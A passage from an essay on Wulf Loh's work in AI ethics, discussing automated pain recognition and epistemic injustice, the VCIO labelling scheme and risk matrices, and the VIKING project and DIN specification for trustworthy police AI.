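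Loh's 2024 article "Generative KI und Epistemische Ungerechtigkeit" connects generative AI with epistemic injustice. One possible connection is through hermeneutical injustice. A language model learns from existing texts, so it will tend to describe an illness in the words of those who have written most about it. A patient who asks it to describe her symptoms for a doctor may get a fluent description that fits her badly, and adopt it. But it might also give her a word she had needed for years.

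Loh has written at greater length about automated pain recognition. *Automated Pain Recognition for Non-clinical Applications* (2025), which he wrote with Alberto Romele, Sascha Gruss, Stephan Frisch and Steffen Walter, deals with uses outside medicine. In 2026 he published the 35-page article "Can You Feel My Pain Tonight?", on automated pain assessment and epistemic injustice, after giving talks under that title in Eindhoven and Rome, according to IZEW.

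Romele had already discussed such systems in a chapter of *Von Menschen und Maschinen*, edited by Gerlek, Kissler and colleagues (2022). He was then working on Tübingen's LOUISA project, which aimed to develop an app that detects pain from facial expressions, body movements and the electrical activity of muscles.

A machine that measures pain could help patients who cannot report it. *AVPENet*, a paper on estimating pain from sounds and images, names newborns, people waking from anaesthesia and people with advanced dementia as such patients. An objective measurement could also support the word of people whose pain others doubt. According to *The downgrading of pain sufferers' credibility*, chronic pain affects more than 35 per cent of people in the West, and many sufferers say that others don't believe them.

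The argument that it may do the opposite can be reconstructed in four premises and a conclusion:

1. People who can describe their pain know something about it that others do not know as well.
2. Doctors and others already give some of these people less credit than they deserve because of who they are.
3. An automated reading seems more objective than a patient's word, so people tend to follow the reading when the two disagree.
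4. The reading is not better evidence of the pain than the patient's word.
5. Following the reading therefore denies patients credit they deserve, and is likely to hurt those whom others already doubt the most.

Romele supports the claim about patients' knowledge by arguing that how people talk about pain is part of pain itself, along with its physical and emotional sides. Questionnaires and rating scales also turn pain into data, but they start from what the patient says. The new systems give outward signs more weight than the patient's words, and their developers present the result as more certain. PainChek, an app for people who cannot put their pain into words, analyses small facial movements and combines them with a carer's observations. Romele points out that it is disputed whether faces reveal emotions reliably, or in the same way across cultures.

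The argument depends mostly on the claim that a system's reading of pain is no better than the patient's own report. In *Capturing Pain with Algorithms*, Lange describes a paradox she found through fieldwork among researchers in this area. Their systems are meant to detect pain without asking the patient, but they are trained using patients' own ratings on a numerical scale as labels. The promised objectivity therefore depends on the subjective reports that the systems are supposed to replace.

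Suppose a patient rates her pain at 8 out of 10 and the app gives it a 3. Roughly, the 3 means that people who looked and moved as she does usually rated their pain at 3. She may be exaggerating, or she may be hiding her pain or have lived with it so long that it no longer shows in her face. The app cannot distinguish between these cases, so the disagreement is a reason to ask her more questions, but it does not show that she is wrong. Lange identifies chronic pain as a central problem for the field, because it fluctuates and people express it differently over time.

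A defender could reply that thermometers began in much the same way. People first trusted them because they agreed with sensations of hot and cold, and later trusted them over those sensations. But temperature exists whether or not anyone feels it, and it is doubtful that pain does. Developers could also avoid relying on patients' reports by training a system on the strength of a heat stimulus instead of on ratings. But the same heat hurts some people more than others, and the usual way to find out how much it hurts someone is to ask them.

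Training data can make the errors more common for some groups than for others. Naeem (2025), in *AI and the Complexity of Pain*, argues that these systems rely on a few bodily and behavioural signs and on datasets that are not diverse enough, which could further harm marginalised groups. She recommends more diverse data and explainable algorithms. These changes would reduce some errors, but the systems would still be estimating what the patient could say herself.

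Outside the clinic, Romele worries instead about what he calls "intelligent habits", an idea from the philosopher John Dewey for habits that people can reflect on and adapt to a situation. A runner learns from experience which knee pains will pass and which mean she should stop. If she relies on her watch instead, she may never learn the difference. Romele offers this as a hypothesis, and testing it would require a study of people who use such devices for months.

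### Hummel's demand for evidence

In *Privilege Under Review*, Hummel (2026) argues that critics of health AI too often assume an epistemic injustice that they need to demonstrate. He asks for evidence that the injustice exists and that it makes a system's effects undesirable even when weighed against its benefits. He does not direct this criticism at Loh, whose 2026 article he cites in passing, alongside a study of racial bias in pain treatment, for cases in which people discredit reports of pain on implausible grounds related to identity. Hummel thus accepts that some patients already receive too little credibility.

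Hummel's challenge does affect the claim that people will follow the reading. Research on automation bias makes this claim plausible, but Hummel distinguishes trusting a machine too much from being prejudiced against a patient. A nurse who believes the app over the patient, regardless of who the patient is, is making a mistake, but it is not clearly a testimonial injustice on Fricker's definition. Critics could appeal to institutional forms of epistemic injustice, which don't require a prejudiced individual, but Hummel wants evidence for those as well.

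Hummel also questions the claim that a system's reading is no better than a patient's report. If a system judges a specific question more accurately than patients do, they may deserve less credit on that question, just as airline passengers have no claim to advise the pilot. He accepts that NarxCare, an American system that scores patients' risk of misusing opioids, causes epistemic injustice. One study found that patients wrongly flagged by part of the system were more likely to report disability, poor health and severe pain. In practice, clinicians have to use such systems even where they know better.

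Pain is a harder case for this test than opioid use, because researchers can later check whether a patient misused a drug but not how much pain she was in at a given moment. If patients' reports set the standard of accuracy, an app cannot be more accurate than the reports. Hummel's other measure, the effect on care, still applies. A hospital could introduce the app on half its wards, then compare how much pain patients report a week later and whether doctors treat some groups less than before. Until someone does this, the argument is a good reason not to let a reading overrule a patient who can speak, but it is not evidence of how often that happens.

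Hummel admits that a demand for evidence can itself be unjust if the accepted kinds of evidence leave out what patients know. People with fibromyalgia, for instance, have lasting pain although established tests find nothing, so a trial that counted only test results would miss their pain.

Even patients who are fully believed may not get the response they need. *Inaudible and invisible* combines Fricker's account with Honneth's theory of recognition, because people in pain need others both to believe them and to see their suffering as worth a response. Wiggleton-Little (2025), in *Pain Dismissal and the Limits of Epistemic Injustice*, describes cases where that response is missing. A doctor may fully believe a Black woman who reports severe pain from fibroids, which are growths in the womb, and still do nothing because such pain seems normal. An accurate reading from an app would only confirm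 what that doctor already believes.

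## Turning ethical principles into requirements for AI systems

Operationalisation means turning an abstract principle, such as fairness, into requirements that someone can check. Without such requirements, a hospital can ask for a fair and transparent pain-assessment app, and the manufacturer can promise one without changing anything. The promise means little until both sides know what would count as breaking it.

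Loh and 16 others wrote the AI Ethics Impact Group's *From Principles to Practice* (2020), which sets out a method for turning ethical principles into requirements for AI systems. The engineering association VDE and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, led the group. By then, well over a hundred sets of AI ethics guidelines existed. Nearly all named values such as privacy and transparency, but it remained unclear how companies should put those values into practice.

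### From a value to a question someone can answer

The group's scheme has four levels: values, criteria, indicators and observables (VCIO). The table follows one value, transparency, down through all four.

| Level | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Value | A general concern that should guide action | Transparency |
| Criterion | Defines when a system fulfils or violates the value | Disclosure of where the data came from |
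| Indicator | A sign to look for, put as a question | Is there documentation of the data's origin? |
| Observable | The possible answers, from best to worst | Full logging with version control; the same through an intermediary; only a summary of data use; no logging |

An inspector could ask the manufacturer of the pain app this question and request the logs. The answer would show where the recordings came from, but not whether they included enough different kinds of patients. Another value, justice, covers that with its own indicators for bias in training data.

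Nobody can deduce the lower levels from the higher ones. The group illustrates this with an example from one of its members, the philosopher Christoph Hubig. Everyone may want a lake to have good water, but a low phosphate level suits people who drink from the lake better than people who fish in it. Anyone can measure the phosphate, but deciding which level counts as good favors one use of the lake over another. Similarly, two people who both want a fair AI system may choose different tests of fairness. The group therefore expects stakeholders to negotiate the details at every level.

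The results go on a label like the energy label on a fridge, with a letter for each of six values. Each letter has to combine many answers, and an average would let a good mark make up for a bad one. The group prefers minimum requirements, as in water quality tests, where a good salt level doesn't make up for a bad phosphate level. If a developer tests a system for bias, finds some and does nothing about it, the effect is the same as if nobody had tested.

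The label doesn't depend on how people use the system. A program that predicts whether a convict will reoffend gets the same letters whether a parole board uses it or someone planning support after release does. The group therefore adds a risk matrix, proposed by Tobias Krafft and Katharina Zweig in 2019, to classify the setting. One axis shows the intensity of potential harm, and the other how much affected people depend on the decision. That dependence is lower if a human filters the output, or if people can switch to another system or challenge the result. Systems in class 0 need no rating, while class 4 covers uses where regulators should ban AI, such as autonomous weapons. For the classes in between, regulators could require, for example, at least a B for every value.

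The VDE published a more detailed version in April 2022 as VDE SPEC 90012. Loh belonged to the project group, along with employees of companies such as BASF, Siemens and SAP. *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation* (Hauschke and Hildebrandt, 2022) now requires structured datasheets for an A in documenting the data's origin, with details of who collected the data and how they collected and handled it. A developer with no documentation gets a G.

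The specification is also more lenient in one respect, because it averages the criteria for each value. No single criterion can decide a value's rating, although certain indicators can decide a criterion's rating on their own. Transparency has four criteria: documentation of the data, documentation of how the system operates, intelligibility and accessibility. If the levels are evenly spaced, a product with a G for intelligibility and an A for the other three would end up between B and C. A buyer who looked only at the final letter would not learn that hardly anyone can understand the product.

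### Placing police AI in a risk matrix

Loh's longest test of such methods was VIKING, a project on trustworthy AI for the police. According to *VIKING*, a page by the German standards institute DIN, the project was needed because investigators of organised crime or terrorism collect more images, recordings and messages than they can review by hand in time. Universities, companies and police forces worked on face recognition, speaker recognition, text analysis and object detection. Loh led the ethics part from January 2022 to March 2025. In the final report for IZEW, Lou Brandner, Simon Hirsbrunner, Theresa Krampe, Wulf Loh and Sol Martinez Demarco describe the ethics team's work.

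The team developed its own risk matrix after comparing several models, including the one from 2020 and the risk levels in the EU's AI Act. One axis combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. The other measures how vulnerable the affected people are and how far they can influence, criticise or contest the system's output. The team places each capability of a system on the matrix separately, so one system can appear at several points. According to IZEW's *Risk Matrix VIKING*, developers should repeat the assessment during evaluation and possibly later, because the system or the circumstances of its use may change.

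Combining likelihood and severity on one axis takes some care. The AI Ethics Impact Group had warned against simply multiplying them, since this would equate a likely but minor harm, such as getting caught in a storm without an umbrella, with an unlikely but severe one, such as a nuclear accident. A wrongful arrest shouldn't be rated the same as a frequent nuisance just because it may be rarer.

The team used face recognition as an example. Searching for a suspect this way belongs high on both axes by the matrix's criteria. A false match can turn an innocent person into a suspect. Brandner and her co-authors say this can do lasting damage to the person's prospects, even if the police later discover the mistake. The person may not know about the search and cannot opt out of it.

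In a search for a missing child, a missed match may be the more serious error, because the search then takes longer or fails. The child depends on the result even more than the suspect does and cannot contest it.

Reducing one of these errors usually increases the other. Face recognition programs typically give each pair of faces a similarity score, and someone has to decide how high the score must be to count as a match. A lower threshold finds more missing children but also produces more false matches. If a program compares one photograph with a million faces and wrongly reports a match once in every 100,000 comparisons, the police will have about ten wrong people to check. They may accept this when looking for a child, but in a murder investigation it could put ten innocent people under suspicion. A single accuracy figure is therefore little help in judging the risk.

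The ethics team seems to have had the most influence on object detection. The project had considered detecting objects in video footage of people, but the team objected that this would involve sensitive biometric data and probably wouldn't work reliably. The developers then chose jewellery and weapons instead, which the team considered much less problematic. The change is a good example of what embedded ethicists can achieve while a design is still open. But the doubts about reliability also gave the developers a technical reason for it, so it is hard to say whether they would have given up a use that worked well.

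### Accountability and officers as assistants

Brandner and her co-authors define accountability as a willingness or duty to take responsibility, whether or not one caused the harm. It mainly involves precautions: someone has to specify the duties and name the person or institution that must fulfil them, and affected people need an easy way to reach that person or institution with questions and complaints. This makes the system more contestable, meaning that people can challenge its output. It also helps with the responsibility gap, because a named body has duties before anything goes wrong, whereas a network may only start dividing responsibility after a crash.

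Contestability is hard to achieve in police work. Loh's account of privacy gives people a say in the rules for their data, but someone who doesn't know that a program has picked out their face can't object. A court or data protection authority could check secret searches on people's behalf, which would be a safeguard but less than having a say themselves.

The team also warns that police officers may become mere assistants to the machine's decisions. Police AI is usually called an "assistance system", but its complexity and apparent authority can lead officers to overlook biases or mistake correlations for causes. Brandner and her co-authors conclude that responsibility for oversight cannot lie with individuals and has to be part of the technology's life cycle, from design to use. Otherwise an officer could take the blame, like the backup driver in Tempe.

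Explanations are supposed to help officers question a result. Metz, Fischer and Keim (2025) report in *Schlussbericht Vertrauenswürdige Künstliche Intelligenz für polizeiliche Anwendungen (VIKING)* on two meetings at which investigators tested the object detection prototype. The investigators often found isolated explanations uninformative, for example a heat map marking the parts of an image that most influenced the result. They much preferred an interactive display that put explanations in context.

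This finding shows that a requirement can be easy to check and still miss its purpose. The ethics team had designed a "system card", a form on which developers record a system's purpose, prohibited uses, potential harms and options for redress. One item is whether users receive an explanation. A developer who supplied a heat map could tick this item even if the officers learned nothing from the map. To guard against this, the card also includes an item on whether users understand the explanation. That item takes longer to check because someone has to ask the users.

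### A specification for the police

In May 2025 DIN published the project's results as DIN SPEC 91517. Maximilian Fischer of the University of Konstanz led the work, with Lou Brandner as deputy, and Loh and Hirsbrunner contributed to the text. The free 68-page document covers legal, ethical and technical requirements for the four uses that VIKING studied. In the project's approach, the law is a minimum and the ethical requirements go beyond it.

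DIN says its *Requirements for trustworthy AI methods in police applications* (2025) is meant to put existing ethical values into practice and defines no new ones. It adds that a consortium can write this kind of specification without involving all stakeholders. VIKING's partners included two police authorities, but DIN lists no organisation that represents suspects, victims or the wider public. This omission is awkward by the standards of Loh's own theory, under which the people whose faces the police search for would surely have an equal say.

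A follow-up project, MATRIX-PRO, is combining the results of VIKING and the earlier police project PEGASUS. According to IZEW's *MATRIX-PRO*, the project aims to create an integrated solution for analysing and linking large amounts of varied data. Investigators will help test and refine the methods, partly at hackathons, according to the Universität Konstanz's *MATRIX-PRO* page.

Linking data can create risks that none of the tools poses alone. A program that recognises a necklace in a photograph is fairly harmless by itself. If the police connect the photograph to messages, voices and faces, they may learn who gave the necklace to whom. An assessment of the necklace detector alone would miss this risk. The German text of DIN's *Anforderungen an vertrauenswürdige KI-Methoden in polizeilichen Anwendungen* (2025) has a section on using several applications together, so the consortium was aware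 that combinations need attention.

### Questions for robot developers

EGAR, which Loh led with Mone Spindler, took a less formal approach. It accompanied seven robotics projects funded by the Baden-Württemberg Foundation. In *The Role of Ethics in Shaping Robotics Development*, Gießler and Franzke (2024) recall that engineers at the first meeting were curious but wondered what ethics could offer people who build robots. Gießler and Franzke answer that ethics can reveal the value judgements already present in a design, and insist that it does more than help engineers comply with the rules.

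Franzke and Gießler published the project's practical answer, *Um ethische Reflexion erweiterte Model Cards für Autonome Systeme*, in January 2026. It adapts the model card, a short document that records a machine learning model's purpose and limits. They chose this format because it came from engineers, who might therefore accept it more readily. Their version adds seven groups of questions on subjects such as the origin of data, possible harm, shared decisions and privacy. Developers have to say, for example, what error rate they consider acceptable, who can correct the robot's decisions and whether the robot will record passers-by.

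In one of their examples, such questions can affect a team's choice between two sensor algorithms that both do the job. The team knows the first algorithm well, but it collects more data than the robot needs. Engineers tend to stay with what they have always used, so they might never consider the second. Having to explain their choice gives them a reason to consider it.

Most of the questions take about an hour, and the answers produce no score, so a good answer on privacy can't offset a bad one on safety, as it could in an average. But without a score, buyers can't easily compare two robots, and the usefulness of the answers depends heavily on the developers' honesty. The cards are voluntary, and Franzke and Gießler themselves say they doubt whether reflective ethical input leads to lasting change. They could find out by returning to the seven projects in a few years and asking which decisions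 the questions had changed.

### Where one measure is not enough

Some ethical conflicts are hard to settle with any form or score. In *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* (2023), Tadayoshi Kohno, Yasemin Acar and Loh construct moral dilemmas for computer security researchers. They compare the conclusions of consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, with those of deontologists, who judge them by duties and rights. Suppose researchers find a flaw in a heart implant that nobody can repair because the manufacturer has gone out of business. A consequentialist may advise silence, because publishing the flaw would frighten patients and help attackers. A deontologist may object that patients have a right to know about a device in their own bodies. Kohno, Acar and Loh don't say which framework is right, but want to help researchers and the committees that review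 their papers discuss such disagreements openly.

In their 2025 comment on large language models in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Leonie Bossert and Loh argue that carbon emissions alone cannot show how sustainable a model is, because it has other ecological and social effects, both harmful and beneficial. Two models might cause the same emissions although one uses scarce water for cooling or depends on badly paid workers to label its data. A company that reports only carbon can leave this out. But a broader assessment brings back the problem of the lake, since someone must decide how much low pay counts against a tonne of carbon. Reporting the effects separately would probably be better than combining them in one score.

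### Can a good score excuse a bad system?

A more basic objection is that checklists and scores can make a system look legitimate even when nobody should build it. Os Keyes, Jevan Hutson and Meredith Durbin made this point in a 2019 satire, *A Mulching Proposal*, about a company that uses an algorithm to select elderly people to turn into food. They audit the algorithm for fairness, accountability and transparency and correct its faults so that it meets all three standards, but the system still kills people.

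The police could face a less extreme version of the problem. A face recognition system that works equally well for every ethnic group would pass an important test of fairness, but removing the bias would also make it more useful to a government that wanted to identify everyone at a demonstration. The AI Ethics Impact Group warned of a related danger, that requirements that cover only a company's procedures may invite "fig leaf behaviour", especially from large firms with well-staffed compliance departments.

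The texts Loh worked on support a reply. In the 2020 scheme, the label is only half of the assessment, and a system whose use falls into class 4 is ruled out whatever letters it receives. Its developers would have to reduce the potential harm or people's dependence on the system until it fitted class 3, which the company in the satire could not do without giving up its business. Brandner and her co-authors also distinguish acceptance, which means that people in fact go along with a technology, from acceptability, which means that it is ethically justifiable, and they don't regard acceptance as sufficient. In its work on object detection, the project dropped a use that the ethics team had criticised.

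This reply is weaker for the later specifications. Hauschke and Hildebrandt describe products independently of risk and leave it to companies, users and governments to set minimum levels. DIN defines no security levels. It is then mostly up to the law whether to forbid a system. The EU's AI Act bans some uses, such as predicting that someone will commit a crime solely by profiling them, but allows police to use face recognition under certain conditions.

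VIKING's plan included face recognition from the start, so the ethics team could influence how the system worked but had little chance to ask whether anyone should develop it. To consider that question fairly, the ministry would have had to ask people outside the project, including some whom the police might search for, before it approved the funding.
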